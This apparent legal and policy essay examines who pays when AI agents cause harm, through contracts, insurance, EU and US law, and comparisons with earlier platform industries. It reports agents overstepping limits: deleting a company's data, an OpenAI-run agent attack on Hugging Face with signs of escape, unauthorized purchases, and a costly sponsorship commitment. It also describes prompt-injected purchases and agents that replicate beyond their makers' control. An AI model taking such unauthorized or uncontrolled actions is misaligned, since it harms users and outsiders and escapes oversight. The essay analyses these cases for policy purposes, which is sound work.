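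Strict liability can also prevent useful tests. Some tests reveal dangers that the developer can fix before millions of people use a model, and the public gets most of that benefit. If the same test were worth another $1,000 to the public, strict liability would stop it even though society should want it. After release, the developer would pay even if a deployer could have prevented the harm much more easily, for instance by not leaving a powerful token in a file. The developer could try to recover the money from the deployer, but small businesses often cannot pay.

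The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has made a similar argument. The companies that met President Trump on September 29 signed a commitment to develop their technology safely, which he called "morally binding".

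Ohm told the senators that the genius of existing law is its ability to adapt old principles to new situations. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used against AI companies. The FTC can already act against a company that makes false promises about safety, though a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to win money for victims.

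Bessent weakened the White House position by speaking as if creators were already liable. They may not be liable under the hacking law, and under negligence law they are liable only if they were careless. Strict liability would come closest to what he described, but it would require a new law or a change in how courts rule.

| | What an outsider must prove against the developer | If the developer was careful |
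|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill, as Hawley described it | Reckless design | The outsider bears the loss, unless the user was reckless |
| Draft CLAIM Act | The agent caused the harm | The developer pays |
| Existing law, which the White House prefers | Usually negligence | The outsider usually bears the loss |

If Bonta's allegations are true, Hugging Face might win under any of the three rows, because a company that ignored signs of escape was arguably reckless as well as careless. The choice among the rows matters more for future victims, who may be harmed by an AI agent from a laboratory that did nothing obviously wrong.

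Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The White House had meanwhile begun to take a firmer tone. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

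## 2024–2026: Contracts, insurance and statutes divide responsibility along the AI chain

While Congress debates who should pay for an agent's mistakes, the companies that sell agents have already assigned most of the risk by contract, usually to the customer.

### Business terms

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI added a clause on agents to its terms, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of Dots, the company's personal agents, are "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what the agents do.

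Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar effect through general clauses, which make a business responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding whether a person should check Claude's output before anyone uses it.

Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS was using when an agent deleted its data. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, a customer who lets Cursor run code without asking first accepts all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* likewise make customers of its coding agent, Devin, responsible for every use that results from their access.

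The companies also limit what they owe a business customer. OpenAI's column below covers its May 2025 agreement. A newer one took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Its machine-written summary still gives the liability cap as 12 months' payments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what it owes the customer | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
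| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities |
| When it indemnifies the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| When the customer indemnifies it | Claims over the customer's own applications or content, or over a breach of the agreement | Claims over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Claims that the customer's data infringes rights, or over use that breaks the agreement |

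Under Anysphere's current agreement, a company in PocketOS's position would probably recover nothing for lost data or revenue, because the agreement excludes both and makes customers responsible for their own backups. Individuals get less protection than businesses. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* caps liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

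These caps do not bind outsiders, who can sue a model provider for the full loss. But an indemnity can require the provider's customer to reimburse it. Suppose an outsider wins $1 million from OpenAI over an application that a customer built on its model. Under the 2025 agreement, the customer would have to reimburse OpenAI, and the cap would not apply. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, since the customer owes money only if the claim concerns the customer's inputs or the customer broke Anthropic's rules.

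All three companies protect customers against claims that AI output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, probably because customers worry about how the companies trained their models, which only the companies can control. Agent mistakes depend partly on the access that customers grant, so the companies have more reason to leave that risk with customers.

Even the copyright promise may not help much with agents, which normally combine a model with other companies' tools. OpenAI withdraws the promise if the customer combined the output with products that OpenAI did not supply, and Anthropic withdraws it to the extent that the claim arises from such a combination.

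SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The product still supports models from Anthropic and Google (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). Anysphere's agreement now extends its protections to SpaceXAI, the group's AI company, and puts both companies under a single liability cap. A customer who uses a Grok model through the tool therefore cannot add SpaceXAI's cap to Anysphere's.

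### Insurance

A business left with this risk would normally insure it. For years ordinary liability policies did not mention AI, so a business could argue that its policy covered an AI mistake like any other. Insurers have begun to exclude AI claims explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation-type claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

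Insurers are worried partly because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $1 million, and almost never more than 20 claims. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the losses come from a single flaw they all share, the insurer has a 1% chance a year of owing $100 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case.

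Other insurers sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected, so one wrong answer from a chatbot that is usually right may not be covered. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them, which gives developers a financial reason to meet it.

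The risk therefore stays with any deployer that accepts an exclusion and does not buy separate cover. Small businesses are the most likely to do this without noticing, and the least able to pay. Uber drivers faced a similar gap in coverage until California specified which insurer had to pay first.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs for the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler, as Haykel (2025) recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account but had not told it to buy anything. The safeguard OpenAI had built to stop Operator from spending money without permission failed.

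Visa and Mastercard announced systems for agent purchases two months later. Mastercard's system gives each registered agent its own stand-in card number, which lets the bank and the seller see that an agent is paying and that the cardholder approved it. Google's payment protocol, released that September, adds signed records of what the user asked for and what was in the cart. These records help prove what the user authorized, but who pays when an authorized agent chooses badly depends mainly on older payment rules and contracts.

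| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief takes over the user's account | The bank or the seller, apart from a limited share |
| The seller sends a broken camera | The seller, through a chargeback |
| The agent orders the wrong camera | The user, unless the seller accepts a return |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into ordering a camera | Unsettled, but the user may struggle to get a refund |

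The user loses in the third case because the seller did nothing wrong and the payment looks authorized. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives her debit card to a relative is liable even if he spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting his payments. A bank could argue that an agent is like the relative, or that software is not a separate person, so the customer made the payment herself.

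OpenAI's terms also make users responsible for purchases that agents make for them. Users must monitor their accounts and take up errors with their bank or payment company. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to merchants that supply product listings, cap the company's liability at $1,000 and require the merchants to indemnify it.

The user is not obviously the least-cost avoider. She can set a spending limit, but she cannot train the agent to ignore hidden instructions. The company behind the agent can, and it can also make the agent ask for confirmation before every unusual purchase. The fourth case resembles an authorized payment scam, except that the criminal deceives the software instead of the customer. Britain makes the two payment firms split most of the loss when a customer is deceived, but its rule covers bank transfers by people, so it would not apply to an agent's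 card purchase.

### Who has which duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, apply it to agents built on general-purpose models, and their three roles roughly match the ones used here:

- **Model providers** must document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control.
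- **System providers**, which are usually the orchestrators, have the heaviest duties if their system is "high-risk". They must manage its risks throughout its life and make it accurate, robust and secure.
- **Deployers** of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

Most duties on system providers and deployers therefore depend on whether the agent is high-risk, which depends partly on its intended use. Hiring is a listed high-risk use, but writing software generally is not. A general-purpose agent is hard to classify, and its provider has an incentive to disclaim the regulated uses. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission took the view that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials show that high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

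Under the amended Act, if a company sells a general office agent and a customer turns it into a tool for screening job applicants, the customer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original company must give the customer technical documentation, tell it about known failures and allow it to run tests, unless the company "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. One sentence in a contract could therefore leave the customer with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to perform them.

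Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge along the chain. They also think that some protections, such as stopping a model from producing prohibited content, work better in the model itself than in each product built on it. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Compensation in Europe

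The AI Act punishes companies that neglect their duties, but it does not set rules for compensating victims. The revised Product Liability Directive does, for products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software as a product, which had long been disputed. It also covers components, so if an agent injures someone because its underlying model was defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either the orchestrator or the model provider.

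The directive weakens the contracts described above in two ways. A company can't use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person. And when the technical evidence is too complex for a victim to prove that the product was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume either point if the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore not liable under the directive for its defects. A company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for defects in both the model and the rest of the product. Companies that release open models to attract paying customers are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the release was part of a commercial activity.

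The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data suffered by individuals, but not damage to property or data used only for work. It does not protect businesses, so it would not help PocketOS or Hugging Face. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped in some such cases by making negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Its main provisions would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the AI's output, and order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by someone else's agent must therefore rely on each country's own negligence law.

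### Bills in the United States

Congress has several proposals besides the Hawley–Murphy bill and the draft CLAIM Act. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a 2025 bill from Durbin and Hawley, would bring AI systems under federal product liability rules. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. "Developer" includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies the system, so it probably covers orchestrators as well as model providers.

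A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later. This would help a victim who, like Heather Oberdorf, cannot trace the company responsible, but the cost would fall on businesses that bought an AI product in good faith from a supplier that then disappeared.

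The bill would also void contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability for harm caused by AI, including terms between a developer and a deployer. The companies would then have to argue over whether a cap of one year's fees is reasonable when a $5,000 subscription can cause a $1 million loss.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would require large platforms to admit AI agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. According to *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of an earlier draft, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of approved agents. Providers could not use their terms to escape these duties, which include following the user's instructions and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

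But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In its example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected, though the provider may have followed her instructions exactly. The firm advises businesses to settle security, record-keeping and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers, which is sensible for a large company but difficult for a small one that can only accept standard terms.

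Other bills would protect developers in return for disclosure or certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish specified information about how their models work and are not reckless. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, would have given developers a defense against injury claims if a private body had certified their models.

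Haykel calls this approach a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary liability. Its supporters hope that companies will disclose problems before anyone is hurt if disclosure doesn't expose them to lawsuits. The bargain resembles the DMCA safe harbor, but it is much easier to check that a video has been removed than that an AI model is safe. An auditor sees the model at one moment, and a certified developer has less reason to fix problems that the audit missed.

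Operator's egg purchase shows the difficulty on a small scale, because OpenAI had a safeguard that an auditor might well have approved. If the loss had been $31,000, immunity would have left it with the user. Haykel's third approach, a no-fault fund that pays victims without deciding who was to blame, could fill that gap. But someone would have to finance the fund, and it would deter carelessness only if careless developers paid more into it than careful ones.

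### One $100,000 loss under three rules

Suppose a hair salon (the deployer) pays an orchestrator $6,000 a year for an AI agent that controls its heating and hot water. The agent runs on another company's model. The model confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius and sets the water far too hot, scalding a customer, who loses $100,000 in medical bills and wages. Each company could have prevented the injury. The salon skipped a temperature limit that the instructions recommended, the orchestrator let the agent choose any temperature, and the model provider knew that its model often confused units. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the salon, 30% on the orchestrator and 20% on the model provider.

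1. **Capped contract.** The customer can recover only from the salon, perhaps because she can't prove what went wrong inside the software. The salon owes her $100,000 and claims it from the orchestrator, which pays only a year's fees.
2. **Negligence with shared fault.** She sues all three companies, and each owes only its own share.
3. **Strict liability with recovery between the parties.** She collects the full $100,000 from the orchestrator or the model provider. Whichever paid then recovers from the other companies according to their fault. If the salon can't pay, the orchestrator and the model provider divide its unpaid share in proportion to their own.

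The table shows each party's final cost when every company can pay and when the salon is insolvent. The insolvent salon has $10,000 and no insurance for AI losses, and anything it recovers from the orchestrator goes to the customer.

| Rule | Salon | Orchestrator | Model provider | Injured customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped contract | $94,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Capped contract, salon insolvent | $10,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $84,000 |
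| Shared fault | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Shared fault, salon insolvent | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, salon insolvent | $10,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $0 |

Shared fault and strict liability produce the same result if everyone can pay. They differ only in who absorbs the salon's missing $40,000.

The jury could not assign a share of responsibility to the agent, because it is not a legal person. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's AB 316 would still let the companies blame one another. The paper advises companies to keep records of the agent's permissions, testing and approval steps. In this example, those records would show who decided not to limit the temperature.

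Contracts could change the figures again. If the orchestrator had agreed to an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, it would also have to pay the model provider's share, which would raise its total under shared fault from $30,000 to $50,000. Caps can also protect business customers, because the three companies' business terms generally limit what each side owes the other. Under strict liability, an orchestrator that had paid the customer in full might recover only $6,000 from the salon because of such a cap, even if the salon were solvent.

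Real laws fall between these rules. Under the EU directive, the customer could claim the full amount from the orchestrator or the model provider if its product was defective, regardless of the contracts. The salon is not a manufacturer, so she would have to sue it for negligence. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could sue the developers directly, but the insolvency rule makes a deployer liable in place of a developer that can't pay, not the reverse. The salon's bankruptcy would matter a great deal to her if only the salon was at fault, but less if she could prove a defect.

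If orchestrators and model providers had to absorb the losses of insolvent deployers, they would have a reason to check that customers were insured. Amazon imposed an insurance requirement on its larger sellers in 2021. Orchestrators and model providers could also build the temperature limit into the software, which would probably cost less than checking every salon's insurance. But they might refuse small customers altogether.

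## What the four histories predict for AI and where the comparison fails

Contracts already divide much of the risk along the AI supply chain, only a few years after companies began selling agents. If the two-stage claim were right, the argument over whether existing law covers AI should also be nearly over, but the older industries give reason to doubt that it is.

The years in the table run from an industry's first prominent denial to the first time a court, regulator or legislature applied a main rule to it.

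| | Online hosts | Payments | Ride-hailing | Marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First denial | 1991: CompuServe is like a newsstand, not a publisher | 2000: PayPal is not a bank and needs few licenses | 2010: Uber is not a limousine company | By 2002: eBay is not a dealer |
| Years until a rule applied | Libel: 4, until Congress reversed the result. Copyright: 7 | About 2 | 3 | Injuries: 18 in California, not yet in Texas. Sales tax: a few, once states began to legislate |
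| What ended the denial | Libel: nothing. Copyright: a statute with a safe harbor | State licensing officials | A state commission that created a new kind of permit | Sales tax: legislatures. Injuries: some state courts |
| Who pays now | Libel: the poster or the victim. Copyright: mostly the infringer or the owner. Harmful design: hosts, subject to appeals | US: firms for most stolen-password losses, customers for most scams. UK: the two payment firms | The company's insurer for crashes its drivers cause; drivers for waiting time | The seller or its insurer, Amazon in some states, otherwise the victim |
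| Denials that survive | "Not the publisher" | "Only a network" (Zelle, so far without success) | "Not an employer" (successful in California), "not a common carrier" | "Not the seller" |

The stages did not come in order in any of the four industries. PayPal was absorbing its sellers' fraud while it told states that it needed few licenses. Uber bargained over insurance in 2014 and still called itself a technology company in 2026. Amazon began enforcing an insurance requirement on its sellers while it told courts that it was not a seller itself. Hosts came closest to reversing the order, since *Sony* was about who is liable for customers' copying and the coverage dispute over libel came later.

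The claim fits the evidence better when applied to one rule at a time. In four of the seven disputes that stand out in these histories (PayPal's licenses, Uber's permit, sales tax and hosts' duties over copyright), the companies mostly stopped denying that a rule applied and argued about its terms instead. In the other three (libel, drivers' employment status and product injuries), the denial won or still works in some places. Dividing the histories differently would change the count, but probably would not show companies giving up the denial in every dispute.

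Companies can also regain a defense they have lost. Congress gave hosts immunity less than nine months after Prodigy's defeat. A California appeals court rejected Uber's argument about its drivers in October 2020, but voters sided with the company in November. In 2026 the *Cox* ruling removed much of the pressure that copyright law had put on internet providers. A company that practices regulatory entrepreneurship may treat a defeat in court as the start of a campaign to change the law.

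### Which conditions end a denial

Several explanations could account for why some denials failed quickly and others lasted. The next table checks six of them against five disputes.

| | Libel (hosts) | Licenses (PayPal) | Permits (Uber) | Sales tax (marketplaces) | Injuries (marketplaces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls price or money | Neither | Money | Both | Money | Money |
| Identifiable injured victims | Yes | Few | Few at first | No | Yes |
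| Regulator already in place | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for recalls |
| Rivals who lose money | No | Not visibly | Taxi owners | Shops | Shops |
| Predictable or insurable cost | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Solvent party to share with | Rarely | Not needed | Drivers' insurers | The buyer | Often not |
| Result for the denial | Became law | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed in some states |

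Injured victims do not seem to end companies' claims that they are just tool providers. Kenneth Zeran and Heather Oberdorf were clearly identifiable victims, but the denials they faced are the two that lasted. A victim usually sues alone, under one state's law, and a ruling in her favor does not bind courts elsewhere. Victims have more influence on how responsibility is divided. After Sofia Liu's death, California decided who had to insure a driver waiting for a ride.

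Control over price or money fits the outcomes better, but imperfectly. Uber set and collected fares, and it lost its argument in California and in Europe. But Amazon took the payment in every injury case and still won some, and Airbnb handled payments and won in Europe. Handling the money makes it easy for a legislature to give a company a duty such as collecting tax, though it does not guarantee that a court will call the company a seller.

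Across the five disputes, whether a company gave up its denial of liability best matches whether a regulator already had power over the activity. The presence of rivals matches less well, because shops that compete with Amazon bear strict liability for defective products, yet Amazon's denial survived. Predictable cost matches about as well as the regulator does, so five disputes cannot separate the two. Both make sense as causes, because a company gives up a denial when complying costs less than an order to shut down.

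Having another solvent firm to share losses seems to matter mostly after it is settled that the law covers a company. British regulators could split scam losses between two payment firms because both could pay. When an Amazon seller disappeared, the loss had to fall on either Amazon or the victim, so Amazon had a strong reason to dispute whether the law covered it at all.

AI agents look like the last column on most of these conditions. The companies charge for the service, some victims are easy to identify, no US agency licenses agents as such, insurers are excluding AI claims, and many deployers are small businesses. The older industries therefore suggest that AI companies' denials of liability will fail in some states and work for many years in others.

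### How law answers a new business model

The problem is older than the internet. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, follow it from Ford's car dealers to Airbnb. They argue that any set of rules assumes a certain kind of business, so a company organized differently will fit the rules badly. They describe four kinds of mismatch:

- **End-run.** The company says that its differences from older firms put it outside their rules. Uber's fight over taxi law is their main example.
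- **Exemption.** The company clearly fits an exception that lawmakers wrote for something smaller. US housing law lets some homeowners who rent out a room discriminate, and Airbnb greatly increased the number of people who could use that exception.
- **Gap.** No existing rule deals with the new problem.
- **Solution.** The rules apply, but the new business reduces the harm that justified them. Rooftop solar panels are subject to rules written for large power companies.

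Regulators can keep a newcomer out ("Block"), leave it alone ("Free Pass"), apply the existing rules ("OldReg") or write new ones ("NewReg"). Biber and colleagues recommend starting from neutrality between old and new kinds of business, which counts against both Block and Free Pass unless there is a good reason for them, such as safety.

Ford's history shows how slowly the law can respond. In the early 1900s Ford wanted to control the dealers who sold and repaired its cars, but worried it might be liable for what they did. Franchising let it work closely with dealers who remained legally independent, much as Uber later did with drivers. Ford then made demands that went beyond the contracts and threatened to drop dealers who refused. Congress did not give dealers a right to sue until 1956. States also stopped carmakers from selling directly to the public, and decades later some of those laws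 kept Tesla from selling in its own showrooms.

On this scheme, the four industries received different responses, and sometimes more than one:

| Industry | Response |
|---|---|
| Online hosts | Free Pass for libel, NewReg for copyright, and in effect Block for Napster |
| Payments | OldReg, after New York and Louisiana threatened to Block |
| Ride-hailing | NewReg in California; the EU's highest court left countries free to choose OldReg |
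| Marketplaces | NewReg for sales tax; for injuries, OldReg in California and Free Pass in Texas |

Three of the four mismatches already appear with AI companies. Workday's argument that it is not an employer resembles an End-run. The research exclusion in the EU's AI Act may work as an Exemption for the tests that went wrong. The American hacking law leaves a Gap when an agent breaks into a system without any person intending it.

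Biber and colleagues deal with regulation and expressly leave tort law aside, so their scheme explains the license disputes better than the injury cases. This limits its use for AI agents, where disputes have mostly been about injuries and losses.

### Reasons to distrust the comparison

The four histories are a biased sample because they feature companies that became famous, most of which survived long enough to negotiate. Napster lost on copyright and went bankrupt, as did Aereo, a television streaming service that broadcasters defeated in the Supreme Court. Neither had the chance to bargain. Netflix upended the video rental business without any serious fight over whether the rules covered it. Generalizing from Uber and PayPal makes the move from denial to bargaining look more typical than it is.

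The gun industry went in the opposite direction, toward more protection from liability. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors, arguing that they had created a public nuisance that raised the city's police and hospital costs. New Orleans had already sued over design, claiming that gunmakers could have built weapons that only the registered owner could fire. Similar suits followed elsewhere, and in 2005 Congress barred most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). The law's stated purpose was to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals when a gun worked as designed.

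Gun makers won immunity even though they had an existing regulator, identifiable victims and enough money to pay some damages. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that no other industry had such protection, although online hosts had had similar protection for nine years. Supporters of immunity warned that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved guns.

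Plaintiffs have concentrated on the immunity's exceptions. The main one applies when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Mexico relied on it to sue Smith & Wesson and a distributor over guns that reached drug cartels, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously found its allegations too weak. Levin and Lytton, in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity*, argue that courts have misread the Act and that it still allows suits based on state statutes. Everytown Law (2026), which campaigns against gun violence, tells lawyers that plaintiffs "can and do win". But bills to repeal all or part of the Act have failed in every Congress since 2013.

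Given this history, the suits against OpenAI may not lead to bargaining. California's case relies partly on public nuisance, as Chicago's did. If enough states sue, AI companies may ask Congress for the same kind of protection.

People who know Section 230 well disagree about whether such protection would be a mistake. Brad Carson, who leads an AI policy group, told the Senate in March 2026 that the law had kept courts from working out questions case by case, as they should have. In *Learning From Section 230*, he warned that a first law deciding who may govern an industry "often becomes the last major law". Techdirt's *Otherwise Objectionable* treats Section 230 as a success whose principles should guide AI rules, because it protected innovation and encouraged moderation without requiring it.

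*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than Techdirt, arguing that almost any liability for advanced AI would become strict liability in practice. It points out that makers of other foundational technologies are largely safe from suits over misuse. That argument is reasonable when a criminal abuses a model, but it does not help much when an agent attacks someone nobody asked it to attack.

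Both sides of the Section 230 debate have reason to expect an immunity granted early in an industry to last. Courts have found ways around parts of Section 230, but slowly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists six failed suits against platforms from 2019 to 2025. It attributes all six failures to Section 230, which is wrong for *Taamneh* and *Gonzalez*, and it omits successes such as *Lemmon*. But the other four are a fair sign that the hosts' denial of responsibility still works.

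### What is different about AI

In the older cases, someone other than the company had usually done the harmful act. A user posted the libel, a driver hit the pedestrian, or a seller shipped the battery. The company could blame that person, and a court could ask whether the company was liable for what that person did. When an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked for, there may be no such person. This weakens a defense like Twitter's in *Taamneh*, which depends on someone else having committed the crime. It also weakens the victim's case, since vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else for which the company can be held liable.

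An AI system's output also comes from the company's own software. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, treats the Munich ruling against Google as part of an old dispute over whether a company is a carrier, like a phone company, or a publisher, like a newspaper. Carson thinks Section 230 does not cover a model's own output, but he wants Congress to say so explicitly because courts once stretched the law.

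Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave a victim with nobody to sue. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wolves. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone is answerable for them:

| | Someone is answerable | Nobody clearly is |
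|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives bad advice | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | "Pit bull": software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents after their makers lose control |

New York City's chatbot told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city is plainly responsible under this scheme. Farrar treats the Hugging Face attack as a wolf, but that seems wrong because OpenAI owned the agents and ran the test, which makes them a badly leashed pit bull. The victim of a true wolf would be in Zeran's position, with a real injury and an untraceable culprit, but might not even have a host to ask for help, as he did.

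Finally, people have sought compensation and court orders over AI much earlier than they did in the four histories. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of *New York Times* reporting, reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had safeguards that an outside body had approved. A nonprofit sued over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

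Regulators sent Uber cease-and-desist letters only four months after it opened, but those letters were about permits. An AI developer has no equivalent of a taxi permit, so its disputes start with harm. This may shorten the coverage stage for general-purpose agents, but that stage will remain where an agent does a job that the law already regulates, such as hiring people or moving money.

### Predictions for each company in the chain

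The model provider has the strongest version of the tool-provider defense when it sells everyone the same access, because it did not choose the customer's purpose or the agent's permissions. But Section 230 and free speech, the arguments that would end a case early, look weak for a model's own output, so the provider should rely on foreseeability and on other companies' mistakes. Copyright may be an exception. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sends out other agents to copy protected articles. The user did not know about the copying, and the developer can cite *Sony*. Three weeks after the paper was written, *Cox* gave the developer a better argument by requiring intent.

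A developer testing its own agents has no customer to share a loss with, just as Amazon has no one to share it with once a seller has vanished. The developer will probably keep arguing that no rule applies.

The orchestrator most resembles Uber and Amazon. It decides what the agent can do without asking, often bills the customer, and has the brand the customer knows. Amazon responded to being in this position by requiring larger sellers to carry insurance. The deployer can hardly deny that liability law covers it, as Air Canada found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law, concludes that a deployer that can configure, limit and stop an agent probably has enough control to be vicariously liable.

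These predictions run to the end of 2030 and assume that Congress grants no broad immunity.

| Company | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, released agents | Most US appeals rulings outside copyright turn on fault, defect or causation | Most dismiss the claims because of Section 230 or the First Amendment |
| Model provider, its own tests | It keeps disputing that the rules cover testing | Developers accept coverage and argue only over the amount, or recover much of the loss from another company |
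| Orchestrator | It becomes the usual defendant when an agent harms an outsider, and requires business customers to carry insurance | Outsiders mostly sue deployers alone, or standard terms still contain no insurance requirement |
| Deployer | It pays its own customers and recovers little from suppliers | Suppliers routinely indemnify customers for agent mistakes, or courts routinely refuse to enforce liability caps |

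The prediction about deployers is the safest because current contracts already work this way. The prediction about orchestrators is less certain because the role may disappear as a separate business. SpaceX now owns both Grok and the tool formerly called Cursor, and OpenAI sells its own agents, so each company has one fewer party to blame.

Congress could overturn the first prediction at any time by passing an AI immunity law. Plaintiffs would then probably look for claims the law doesn't bar, as gun plaintiffs did when they turned to the exceptions in the gun industry's immunity law and social media victims did when they turned to claims about product design. A sharp and lasting fall in new lawsuits after an AI immunity law would refute this prediction. In Europe, companies should start disputing how to divide liability sooner. The EU's new product liability rules, which will cover products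 put on the market from December 9, 2026, leave the model provider and the orchestrator to argue with each other over who bears an injured person's loss.

### What scholars propose

Most scholars of agent liability have moved past coverage to designing ways to divide losses. A case from Davos helps compare their proposals. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

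Yao would ask when the agent went beyond the job its user had authorized. If the user directs each step, the agent is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, courts can borrow the tests they use for contractors. If the agent drifts from the goal without checking, it resembles an employee acting for his own purposes, and strict product liability may fit. Heyneman authorized the outreach but not a large payment, so the agent's failure to ask for approval counts against the company that built it. The proposal depends on a full log of what the agent did, and the company being sued will often hold that log.

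Mukherjee and Chang worry that an agent's independence can shield everyone from liability, because the user gave only a general instruction, the deployer could not supervise each step, and the developer sold a general tool. They propose that courts treat the agent's behavior as evidence about the people involved. Its apparent goal would be evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences evidence of foresight, and its safeguards evidence of care. In the Davos case, if the agent could work out the price but had no spending limit, that would count against whoever left the limit out. Their earlier article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), accepts that users should answer for AI that they direct closely, as they would for a spreadsheet.

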